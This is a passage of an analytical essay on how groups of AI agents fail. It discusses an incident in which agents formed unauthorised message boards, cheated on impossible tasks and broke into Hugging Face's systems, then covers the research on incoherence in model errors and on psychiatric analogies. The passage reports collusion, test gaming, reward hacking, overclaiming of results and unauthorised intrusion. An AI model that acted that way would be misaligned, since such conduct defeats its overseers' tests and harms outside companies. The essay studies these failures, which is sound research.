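The agents did better on questions they could check. Their working environments sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running out of memory. The agents dropped this theory after some reported restarts with plenty of memory free. One agent predicted when the next restarts would come, and others quickly pointed out that the prediction had been wrong. Simon compares the group to a cult because it built so much on a false belief. But cults are known for keeping their beliefs despite contrary evidence, and it is not clear that these agents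 ever received evidence against their belief about the scorer.

### Four explanations

An explanation of the July incident has to cover both why the agents formed a group and why the group then spent days on the wrong problem. Two of the explanations below, a disordered group agent and a false premise, mainly concern why the group worked on the wrong problem. The other two, a shared disposition and impossible tasks, mainly concern why the group formed, so one of them could be true alongside one of the first two.

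| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The group was a disordered agent | Post reliable evidence on the board that nobody reads the transcripts | The group ignores the evidence or explains it away |
| The group was capable but had a false premise | The same | The group soon stops working on the transcripts |
| Every copy of the model had the same disposition | Give the same tasks to a model that has had no training in teamwork | Far fewer agents contact one another |
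| The agents were responding to impossible tasks | Give the same model only tasks that it can solve | Far fewer agents contact one another or cheat |

**A disordered group agent.** The July group came closer to having goals of its own than a typical online movement does. Each agent's task was to find one flag, but the group looked for a way to pass every task and used up some of its members in the search. It also responded to news as a unit might, with hundreds of agents leaving their work to join an attack on Hugging Face's systems within hours of one agent finding a way in. These facts can be explained without a group agent, however, because a general way to cheat would have helped nearly every member, and many were inclined to help one another anyway.

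The evidence for a *disorder* is weaker. A disorder requires a process that fails to do its job, but the agents had never set up a process for checking what they took from the paper, just as the company never had anybody to inspect its pipes. Their handling of the restarts also suggests that the group could correct its beliefs when it had the means. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, worries that systems that can communicate may more easily develop misaligned goals of their own. That could happen, but in July the aim of passing the test came from the agents' individual tasks, and the group mainly gave them better ways to pursue it.

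The idea that the agents were **a capable group with a false premise** best explains the wasted effort. If a scorer had been reading the transcripts, most of what the agents did would have made sense as a way to get past it. Nobody has run the test in the table, so we can't be sure that the agents would have accepted the truth. The false premise also doesn't explain their willingness to break into another company's systems, since many of them understood that this was outside their task.

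**The same disposition in every copy.** Agents organised themselves more than once without learning how from an earlier group. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the internal system where agents had been leaving messages, which erased the messages. Two days later, new agents were leaving messages again, and they set up two separate boards within about five hours of each other. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. If the fault had belonged to one group, it would have ended when that group's members and records were gone.

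Training may have produced such a disposition. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that earlier training runs reinforced complex cheating by the internal model because it had worked. Simon adds that OpenAI traces the unauthorised channels to training in which several agents worked together. Developers want this kind of teamwork. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that he was "not so surprised" by the agents' collaboration, because it is a trend in the industry.

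But the agents also shared the same tools and the same kind of task, so copies with no special disposition might have done the same thing. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not limited to one model, though OpenAI trained both. If copies do share a disposition, they may also misread a paper in the same way, which would make another copy's agreement even weaker evidence.

**A response to impossible tasks.** ExploitGym has 989 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved before the incident. ITPro reports that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Simon also mentions an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, strengthened a pattern inside a model that they had labelled "desperation". The model then cheated more often on an impossible coding task. The researchers stress that this does not show that the model felt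 anything.

Impossible tasks cannot be the whole cause. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents and spread the impossible programs evenly among them, at least 6,000 agents had no honest way to succeed, yet only about 1,200 joined the board. Many of the rest may have run out of budget first or never found the board. The agents on the German wiki also organised themselves, though they had ordinary research tasks that nobody has shown to be impossible.

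According to ITPro, one of OpenAI's lessons was that AI should be allowed to give up. An evaluator could test this by giving the same model the same impossible tasks and letting half of the agents report a task as impossible without losing credit. If impossible tasks were the main cause of the cheating, few of those agents should look for a way to cheat. If the model's disposition matters more, many of them will still open a channel and start helping one another.

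## Whether failing systems pursue a wrong goal or no stable goal

If every copy of a model has the same disposition, its failures should follow a pattern. But people also call a system mad when they can't find a pattern in what it does. A man with a fixed delusion that his neighbour is poisoning him may be quite predictable, and will probably keep refusing the neighbour's food. A patient delirious with fever may be harder to predict, pulling out her drip one minute and asking for breakfast the next.

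A system with a wrong goal needs different precautions from one with no stable goal. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills. If it has learned to favour one supplier, it will overpay that supplier every month, and running it three times will produce the same wrong payment. Somebody has to compare the payments with the contracts and correct whatever taught it to overpay. If it makes a different mistake each time, the results of three runs will differ and reveal the problem, and waiting a day before paying will leave time to stop the payment.

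### A ranking of hot messes

Many warnings about AI assume that a very intelligent machine would pursue a single goal relentlessly, so that even a slightly wrong goal would be disastrous. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned this assumption in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023). He pointed out that people are intelligent yet change their minds and undermine their own plans, and he suggested that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

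He tested the idea with the help of fourteen people he knew, who all had or were working towards a doctorate and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people, and institutions such as companies and governments. Five people, including one of those four, ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The coherence raters had to consider how well a single fixed goal would explain an entry's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it avoided undermining itself. None of the fourteen knew the hypothesis.

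One group of raters judged how intelligent each entry was, and another judged how coherent it was. Entries rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. This held separately for living things, AI models and organisations, though the correlation was weaker for organisations. If the raters were right, more intelligent organisations tend to behave less like an agent with one steady goal.

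Sohl-Dickstein also wondered whether organisations might be more coherent than individual people, because their internal rules can direct many people towards one goal. The survey can't settle this. At least one rater placed every organisation above every individual for intelligence because organisations consist of people, and the rater did not know how else to compare them.

He called the survey a pilot because it collected the opinions of only a few people with similar backgrounds. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed wildly about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. They may also have found intelligent creatures harder to understand. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we can guess the purpose of fewer of its actions.

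The list of organisations may have produced part of the correlation. An organisation can become well known because it is clever or because it is well run, and organisations that are neither seldom come to mind. Among those that come to mind, the less clever ones will tend to be well run, even if the two qualities are unrelated in organisations generally.

A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post about Sohl-Dickstein's later work, points out that the question about coherence combines whether a system has a simple goal with whether its parts work against each other. A company that makes both pianos and motorcycles has complicated goals, but its divisions may cooperate well. Two shopkeepers can share a simple goal and still keep cancelling each other's orders. Calling their shop mad at least points to something going wrong, whereas the piano company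 is only harder to describe.

An organisation with low coherence can still do harm. The raters placed the US Congress near the bottom for coherence, but it still passes laws that people have to obey. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that an entity's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. By this measure, an organisation with 10 units of capability that uses 90 per cent coherently has an effectiveness of 9, while one with 100 units that uses 30 per cent coherently has an effectiveness of 30.

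He would prefer a less subjective measure. For an organisation, he proposes finding the share of its staff, money or time that goes to activities not directly linked to its mission. This would also take judgement, since it isn't obvious whether to count the hours a charity spends on fundraising.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

AI models allow a more direct test, because an experimenter can give one model the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this and split each model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and *variance* is how widely its results scatter around their own average. Sohl-Dickstein was one of the team. They define a model's incoherence as the share of its error that comes from variance:

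error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

The measure ranges from 0 to 1. Four imaginary systems that each estimate a number show how it works:

| How far each estimate misses | Bias² | Variance | Squared error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always +3 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| +3 or −3, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| +1 or +5, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| +0.1 or −0.1, equally often | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

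The first two systems are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent way. We could fix the first by subtracting 3 from every estimate and the second by averaging many estimates. The last system is as incoherent as the second, although it is almost exactly right every time. Incoherence describes the kind of errors a system makes, regardless of their size.

For programming tasks, the team checked which automatic tests an agent's code passed in each run. Suppose a task has two tests. One agent always passes the first and never the second, while another passes each test half the time. Both pass half the tests on average, but the first agent's incoherence is 0 and the second agent's is 0.5.

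On the programming measure, an agent can become more incoherent as it gets better. If it passes a test with probability *p*, its error on that test is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is *p*. An agent that goes from passing each test 20 per cent of the time to 80 per cent therefore becomes four times as incoherent, while its error falls by three quarters.

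### Longer work, harder questions and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On the science and general knowledge questions, they asked the main commercial models to give a probability for each option, so that a model could express doubt instead of guessing.

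Their clearest finding is that incoherence rose as the work got longer. Errors were most incoherent on the questions a model reasoned about longest, and in programming, incoherence rose with the number of actions an agent took. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time, though the team chose this example because its variance was among the highest.

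Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. A commenter on the LessWrong post thinks the result is obvious, because harder tasks cause more mistakes. But those mistakes can also be consistent. If a tax rule has an exception that few people know, most people will give the same wrong answer, and the error will be mostly bias.

For each question, the team also split each model's answers into those with more reasoning than its median for that question and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. The programming runs showed the same pattern when the team split them by number of actions. Task difficulty can't explain this difference, but long reasoning may still not cause the incoherence, since a model may reason for longer when its attempt is already going wrong.

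When the experimenters instead let models reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. The team thinks the extra reasoning may help models correct their mistakes, but did not establish how this works.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were less incoherent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but about as incoherent or slightly more so on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, while larger Llama 3 models were not more incoherent than smaller ones on the hardest questions.

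In a separate experiment, the team trained very small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. This supports the hot mess theory in one narrow setting, where the experimenters supplied both the goal and a perfect example of how to reach it.

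### What the measure leaves out

The LessWrong critic accepts that the paper could honestly report a link between task length and incoherence. He or she objects to the word "incoherence" because it suggests a confused system with no stable purpose, whereas the experiments measured how much errors vary between attempts. The critic gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, but it makes hardly any errors, so it could be extremely good at pursuing a goal we dislike.

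Consistent errors do not show that a system has a wrong goal. A pupil who always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has a bias, but she isn't trying to promote Sydney. Conversely, erratic behaviour does not show that a system lacks a stable goal, since a goalkeeper who dives left or right at random is always trying to stop the ball. One commenter makes a similar point about games in which the best strategy is to play unpredictably. A better test for a goal is whether the system adapts when its circumstances change.

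The critique also argues that bias in the small models came from lack of ability. An archer with weak arms will shoot consistently short, but that doesn't mean she is aiming at the grass. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction between ability and propensity confusing, because a propensity is just a tendency to behave in a certain way. That definition is enough for measuring errors, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Getting stronger would help the weak archer reach the target, whereas an archer who was aiming at the grass would hit the grass more accurately.

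One member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper mostly uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written much too hastily. In the revised post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

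He still defends the paper. On model size, he says more intelligent systems were clearly more incoherent in two of the three settings, but those two are his survey and the experiment with very small models. The evidence for ordinary language models remains mixed.

A deeper disagreement is over what the results imply about future AI. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a goal nobody intended. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. The critic thinks no experiment of this kind could support that forecast for superhuman systems. Sohl-Dickstein replies that trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and that he trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

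Those trends cover only what the tests include. According to the critic, an AI that hides its intentions would look friendly during testing, and its few errors might vary a good deal. Sohl-Dickstein answers that such an AI would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the wrong result. This is true in situations where the AI acts on its hidden goal, but a test that includes no such situation would miss the bias.

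The tasks also had clear right answers, and the team believes that training had not rewarded the models for anything else. They warn that when training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias may dominate as other errors shrink. OpenAI's agents worked together for days in July 2026, which is evidence that AI systems can fail by persistently pursuing an aim. The paper therefore supports checking long tasks for erratic errors, but it gives little reason to stop checking for wrong goals.

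### Evidence from newer models

The team did its research in the summer of 2025, and companies have released much more capable models since. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that agents chose similar types of action each time they tried a task, but varied the order. An agent may therefore have a fairly stable idea of what to do but carry it out inconsistently. The paper also reports that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, although their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

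*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks by eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. A fault that the study labels "Uncorrected-SelfAware" occurred in 82.5 per cent of attempts, and the agents claimed more than their results supported in 78.1 per cent. Failures this common look more like bias than random variation. But each model attempted each task only once, so we can't tell whether a second attempt would have gone wrong in the same place. An agent could also overclaim on every attempt but reach a different false conclusion each time.

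Repeating the 2025 method on current models would take many attempts at each long task. The experimenters would also need a standard for a correct result, which is much harder to set for a piece of research than for a multiple-choice question.

### What a hundred copies can correct

The most dependable way Hägele and colleagues found to reduce incoherence was averaging. They had o4-mini answer each science question 320 times and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 answers. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² and variance are both 4, averaging four answers reduces variance to 1, so total error falls from 8 to 5 and incoherence from 50 to 20 per cent.

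This suggests that a group could be more reliable than its members, but the benefit depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. Suppose that *k* members each have errors with variance *s*², and that the errors of any two members have correlation *r*. When we average their answers, the variance of the group's error is the sum of all the individual variances and covariances, divided by *k*². There are *k* variances of *s*² and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances of *rs*², so the result is

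*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*]

For *s*² = 9, this gives:

| Members | No correlation | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.71 | 4.95 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.98 | 4.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 4.50 |

If members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred members do about as well as two with unrelated errors, and adding another 900 makes almost no difference. Copies of one model are likely to have correlated errors because they learned from the same data in the same way.

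This is consistent with the o4-mini experiment, in which variance kept falling as the groups grew, because that experiment measured variance over repeated answers to a single question. A mistake that o4-mini made every time therefore counted as bias. The formula covers errors over many questions. A model might estimate too high on one question and too low on the next, and all its copies would do the same. These shared mistakes make the copies' errors correlated.

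If the shared mistakes average out to zero over all the questions, *r* is the share of a single copy's error that comes from bias, and 1 − *r* is its incoherence. At a correlation of 0.5, a single copy is 50 per cent incoherent. Averaging a hundred copies leaves the shared error at 4.5 but cuts the random part from 4.5 to 0.045, so the group is only about 1 per cent incoherent. A hundred rather erratic copies can, as a group, give the same wrong answer nearly every time. An observer might conclude that the group has a fixed false belief or a strange goal of its own, although its members only share a weakness that averaging could not remove.

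Different models may cancel more of one another's errors than copies of one model would. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) asked six models to find where an agent's work had gone wrong. All six were systematically biased, but some caught more real failures and flagged more good runs, while others missed more failures and raised fewer false alarms. Ten copies of one model would repeat its bias, but if two models had opposite biases, their disagreements would show a person where to look.

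Mixing models has limits. The best judge found the exact point of failure in only 26.8 per cent of the long programming runs, and averaging can't supply information that all the models lack. Models from different companies may also share mistakes. Research by Elliot Kim and others in 2025, cited by Hägele and colleagues, found that larger models tended to make more closely correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

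### When a group is steadier than its members

A group will usually be steadier than its members if they work separately and somebody combines their answers before anyone acts. Voting can steady a group even more than averaging does, as with the 101 farmers who reported their signals independently. But if 101 independent copies each have a 40 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 2 per cent of the time. Voting makes the group much more consistent in both cases, but it helps only when the members are more likely to be right than wrong.

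Working in sequence has the opposite effect. If ten agents pass a calculation along and each adds an independent error with variance 9, the final result has a variance of 90, whereas the average of ten separate calculations would have a variance of 0.9. Checking each step can stop errors from accumulating if the agents can still undo the step, but Hägele and colleagues note that they often can't outside a test. For example, if one agent permanently deletes a customer's records, a later check can't restore them, even if the other nine agents would have kept them.

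Members who copy one another can also make a group less steady. If a hundred people each toss a coin to choose between two restaurants, each restaurant will usually get between 40 and 60 people. If they follow the first few arrivals instead, all hundred may go to one restaurant on Monday and the other on Tuesday. AI agents that conform to one another are similarly unpredictable near a tipping point, and so is a country that picks a new dictator by lot for every decision.

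Once a conforming group has settled on an answer, however, it may be very hard to move. Someone who watches it only once may think the outcome was inevitable and take the group's stubbornness for a fixed purpose. With AI agents, an experimenter can check this by rerunning the group and splitting the variation in its results, as Hägele and colleagues did for single models. If the group keeps settling on the same wrong answer, its members or its rules probably favour that answer. If it settles on a different answer each time and defends each one just as firmly, it is stubborn but has no stable goal.

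## When the comparison supports a prediction

A group of AI agents that defends the same wrong answer in every run looks a lot like a person with a fixed delusion. According to premise 4 of the reconstructed argument, such a similarity can help us predict what the group will do. But many such similarities don't help us predict anything. For example, the person and the group may both ignore good evidence, yet a drug that helps the person has nothing to act on in the group. We need a way to tell which features of an illness to expect in a group.

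### What connects the known feature to the predicted one

Counting similarities does not show whether a comparison supports a prediction. The philosopher Thomas Reid used this method in 1785, when he thought it reasonable to suppose that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why the method fails, and gives a case in which the closer likeness makes the worse argument. The argument is that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago and less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then, because freezing temperatures hinder life.

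The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. *Horizontal* relations are similarities between the two cases, such as the fact that the Earth and Mars both have moons. *Vertical* relations hold within one case, such as whatever connects the Earth's moon to life on Earth. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal, with no strong reason to deny that the same kind of cause operates in the second case. She also rejected an analogy if the two cases differed in something essential. Physicists once learned a lot by treating heat as a fluid, but in her view the analogy failed when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

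Paul Bartha, another philosopher, proposed two similar but looser conditions. The first case must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the predicted feature, and no critical difference may prevent the same kind of connection in the second case. The connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong correlation. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning as they attract electricity. He knew of no cause linking the twelve properties to this one, and he wanted someone to test the guess by experiment.

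Franklin's example suggests that an analogy can at least pick out an idea worth testing. In *A causal approach to analogy*, Pietsch distinguishes predictive from conceptual analogies, and a comparison could give us useful new words for a group without predicting anything about it. John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on facts about its own subject. If he is right, there is no single answer to whether premise 4 holds, and we have to judge each prediction separately.

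### Mood swings and the economy

The LessWrong commenter of 2011 feared that someone would predict the economy from mood swings. For example, an economist might argue that the present boom will end in a slump because people with bipolar disorder often become depressed after mania. The economy may well slump, but the comparison gives us no reason to expect it, because nobody has shown that whatever causes these patients' depression also operates in an economy.

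The economist could try again with a more definite link. Perhaps a person in very high spirits expects too much of her plans, takes on more than she can manage, and becomes discouraged when the plans fail. Investors might also expect too much, lend too freely, and stop lending when borrowers cannot repay. This argument is better because it rests on a specific process that could occur in both cases. The economist can check it by comparing investors' forecasts with what later happened. After that, she no longer needs the comparison with the patient, which only gave her the idea.

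The comparison supports a stronger inference when both systems respond to delayed information. Some patients with heart failure breathe deeply and then hardly at all, in a slow cycle, partly because their blood takes longer to travel from the lungs to the sensors that detect its carbon dioxide. By the time the sensors respond, the breathing is already too deep or too shallow. A shop that orders stock using month-old sales figures also corrects too late, so a shorter delay should reduce the swings in both its stock and the patients' breathing.

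### A brain is also a collective

The commenter's objection, that groups and minds work by different mechanisms, is weaker if an individual mind is itself a kind of group. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, argued in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that a mind consists of many small processes, none of which is intelligent by itself. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), the biologist Michael Levin extends the idea to living cells. He calls all intelligence collective, because even a person who feels like a single self consists of a huge number of cells, which together have goals and memories that no single cell has. Comparing a patient with a company therefore means comparing two collectives, and in either one the parts may work together badly.

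This removes one reason to think groups cannot resemble people, but it doesn't show that any particular group does. A motorway full of cars also has many parts. A defender of premise 4 still has to name a fault that can occur in both a brain and a group.

Some candidates come from *computational psychiatry*, which models mental disorders as faults in how the brain processes information. *Integrating Evolutionary, Cultural, and Computational Psychiatry* explains that researchers take this approach partly because existing diagnoses predict poorly which treatments will work. In one of the field's theories, *active inference*, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and reduces any mismatch by revising the prediction or acting to make it come true. How far it revises a prediction depends on *precision*, roughly the confidence it places in a source of information.

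Formally, precision is the inverse of variance. In the simplest case, an expectation *m* with precision *p* and an observation *x* with precision *q* combine as follows:

estimate = (*pm* + *qx*) / (*p* + *q*)

Suppose a man expects a stranger's hostility to be 10 on a scale from 0 to 10, but her behaviour suggests 0. If his expectation and his observation are equally precise, he will settle on 5. He will settle on 9 if the expectation is nine times as precise as the observation, and on 1 if the reverse is true.

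*Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (Pio-Lopez, Kuchling and colleagues, 2022) reviews the proposal that hallucinations and delusions come from giving too much precision to prior beliefs. Other signs of schizophrenia seem to involve giving too much precision to the senses. When a machine pushes on healthy people's hands and they try to reproduce the push, they usually press too hard because they underestimate their own force. Patients with schizophrenia are more accurate. The theory can explain one illness by errors in opposite directions, so it is hard to refute unless somebody measures the precision before predicting the symptom.

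The team, which includes Levin, then applied the theory to embryos. In their simulations, a few identical cells have to arrange themselves into a body with a head and a tail. Every cell has the same plan and infers its place in it from the other cells' chemical signals. If a cell's expectation that it belongs in the intestine is too strong, for example, it will not respond to signals that it should become something else. Three simulations with the wrong precision produced malformed bodies. In a fourth, two cells had too much precision, and the team corrected the defect by weakening those cells' signals and making them less sensitive to other cells.

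The simulations show that one abstract fault can disrupt both a model of a brain and a model of a growing body. Pio-Lopez and colleagues also predicted that thioridazine, an antipsychotic that blocks dopamine receptors and may reduce sensory precision, would cause malformations in frog embryos, and it did. This is weak support, because many drugs deform embryos and thioridazine also affects other receptors. Predicting which malformation will occur, or reversing one by restoring sensory precision, would be more convincing. The researchers do not claim that particular psychiatric conditions correspond to particular malformations.

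### What the abstract description adds

In *The multiscale wisdom of the body*, Levin (2024) argues that doctors could find new treatments by approaching the body as a collective intelligence, whereas working up from genes and molecules limits them to micromanaging the parts. To make a similar case for companies and committees, someone would have to name a prediction that follows from describing the group as a collective intelligence but not from an account of how the group works.

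Suppose a company revises its sales forecast every month, giving the old forecast nine times the weight of the latest figures. If demand suddenly drops by 100 units, the forecast will be 90 units too high after one month, 81 after two, and about 48 after seven. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out without thinking about delusions, so calling it an "overweighted prior belief" is correct but adds nothing to the prediction.

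The abstract description is more useful when nobody knows the rule. It suggests giving the company both reliable and unreliable reports to see whether the reliable ones change its forecast more. A psychologist could give a patient a similar test.

When two systems obey the same equation, we can reuse the mathematics. In both Ohm's law for electric current and Poiseuille's law for liquid in a pipe, the difference in voltage or pressure equals the flow multiplied by a constant. If we know how water divides between two pipes, we therefore know how current divides between two wires. But we can transfer only what follows from the shared equation. Current doesn't spill out of a cut wire the way water spills out of a cut pipe. Similarly, if a patient and a committee both give old beliefs too much weight, we can expect both to change their minds slowly, but we have no reason to expect the committee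 to share the patient's other symptoms, such as hearing voices.

### A psychiatrist interviews a language model

A language model may resemble a person because it has learned from what people wrote, which is not true of companies or embryos. In April 2026, Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. This long report on the model's abilities and risks includes an outside psychiatrist's assessment of the model.

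The psychiatrist spent about 20 hours talking with an early version of the model, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind behaviour. The model seemed to have a relatively healthy personality with some neurotic traits, such as exaggerated worry and compulsive compliance, and showed no sign of psychosis. The psychiatrist also wrote 400 emotionally charged prompts to provoke eight psychological defences, such as denial, and 75 control prompts. Another Claude model scored the answers and found defences in 2 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent for Claude Opus 4, an older model, and 4 per cent for Opus 4.6.

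The assessment predicts that the model will cope well with stressful conversations but be mildly rigid. It also predicts that the model may suppress distress about failure to perform well, which could make it less adaptable. Anthropic calls the assessment exploratory and does not treat it as evidence that the model works like a human mind.

The same document gives a reason to be careful with interviews. Eleos AI Research, an independent group, found that the model's stated preferences only weakly predicted which harmless tasks it would choose. The model tended to say it preferred creative and complex tasks, but it did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Eleos also found that the model's statements about itself closely matched the description of Claude's nature in a document Anthropic wrote to guide its behaviour. An interviewer may therefore mostly learn what the model was trained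 to say.

Measurements inside the model may be more informative. In one case, the model tried 847 times to use a tool that returned no output. A pattern of activity that Anthropic associates with desperation gradually strengthened as the model tried stranger workarounds. This links the model's internal activity to its actions, although a single transcript can't show that the activity caused them.

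Fukui (2026), a psychiatrist, replies in *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* that the psychodynamic approach is only one of several. Where the assessment describes a compulsion to perform, a cognitive-behavioural therapist might describe a belief that one's worth depends on success, and would ask different questions. He also notes that a patient may play the cooperative patient to avoid real engagement, and the test of eight defences does not cover this. If Anthropic used the scores in training, the newer models may simply have learned to avoid answers that the scorer counts as defensive. Fukui does not claim that this happened.

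Fukui's most important objection is that this psychiatrist had only the conversations as evidence, whereas psychiatrists check what a patient says against the patient's history, relatives' accounts and later behaviour. So the assessment may describe only the kind of text the model writes in a clinical interview. He also cites his experiment in which agents told to treat their peers as individuals became the main source of "pathology", but the flaws in his index make this weak support. The objection doesn't depend on that experiment, because Eleos did the kind of check he asks for and found that the model's statements were a poor guide to its choices.

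### Three tests for an AI model of an illness

Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose stricter tests in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* They begin with a 2025 study in which GPT-4 filled in an anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first. After GPT-4 read about an event such as a car accident or a military ambush, its score rose to a level that indicates high anxiety in people. The score partly fell after it read a relaxation text. GPT-4 may have entered something like an anxious state, or it may have written the answers that usually follow such a story.

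To claim that an AI system reproduces a human psychiatric process, a study has to meet three criteria:

- **Cause.** The experimenters compare the system with an identical copy that did not have the same experience.
- **Alternatives.** They rule out explanations that involve no process shared with people, above all that the model is continuing a familiar kind of text.
- **Correspondence.** The results fit one theory of the human process and not its rivals.

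To test the second criterion, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three correctly predicted the rise and the fall, and the size of each. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of the text, since a model would give the same answers either way. In a similar study from 2026, a mindfulness exercise more than halved models' emotion ratings even when nobody had induced an emotion in them.

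Research on learned helplessness shows why the third criterion is necessary. Dogs that had received shocks they couldn't control later failed to escape from shocks they could have ended. For decades, psychologists thought the dogs had learned that nothing they did would help. Another possible explanation is that passivity is the normal response to long-lasting shocks, and that animals learn to suppress it when they can stop the shocks. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment.

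Researchers then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while they could end their shocks by turning a wheel. These rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had any control. This result fitted the second theory, in which the silenced region suppresses passivity. A helpless group, or a helpless AI model, could likewise resemble a patient in all its ordinary behaviour but work differently.

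Schulz and Scheuber applied their criteria to 43 published studies. None of the studies of models trained on text had tested whether the model was just continuing familiar text. Three had compared rival theories, but none conclusively. Two language models classified the studies and agreed on 41 of them, though both may have made the same mistakes.

Schulz and Scheuber ran one of the three inconclusive studies themselves. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. The copies in each pair did the same things and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. In all sixteen pairs, that copy later learned a new task faster. The design is promising because nothing the copies read described helplessness. But they still need to give an untrained copy a written account of the same history and see whether reading it has the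 same effect.

### From one model to a population

Even if GPT-4 was only continuing a text, knowledge of people helped predict its answers, much as a script helps us predict what an actor will say. The training text provides the connection that Bartha requires. Schulz and Scheuber accept that a therapy trial on a language model could forecast how patients will respond, if somebody then checks the forecast against real patients. Such forecasts will probably be less reliable for things people have seldom written about.

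The agents in a population may have read about panics and may write like people in a panic when they think they are in one. But what the population does also depends on how many agents there are, who receives whose messages and how a program combines their answers. Engineers choose these arrangements, so the agents do not inherit them from human text.

Suppose AI agents have learned from human writing to pass on alarms, and each agent that receives a false one has a 20 per cent chance of passing it to each of its contacts. If every agent has four contacts who haven't yet heard the alarm, it will pass the alarm to 0.8 others on average. The alarm will then reach about five agents in all (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5) and die out. If every agent has ten such contacts, it will pass the alarm to two others on average, and most of the population may soon receive it. The agents are equally excitable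 in both cases, so a psychiatrist who interviewed one could not tell which population would panic.

### Better agents or better rules

The same distinction matters when we try to repair a failing group. We can replace its members with more capable ones or change the rules for how they share and use information. Han (2026) calls a set of such rules an *institution* and, in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, compares the two repairs in experiments that isolate four places where a group can fail.

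In the first experiment, the agents had to find one correct answer out of twelve using sixteen clues, such as "neither K nor E", but each agent saw only a few clues. Under the better rules, a program checked the agents' reports against the clues they saw and put the valid ones into a shared table. A group of three agents was right 26 per cent of the time when each agent saw two clues, and 96 per cent when each saw four. When four agents covered all sixteen clues, the group was always right. A more capable model does not make up for missing clues, because it can't reason from facts that nobody has passed on.

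| Where the group fails | Problem in the experiment | Change in the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Each agent sees only some of the clues | Collect all the clues in a shared table | A small model beats a large one without the table by 58 percentage points |
| Deciding what to believe | Several reports repeat the same wrong cue | Check each report against its source | A small model beats a large one without the check by 68 points |
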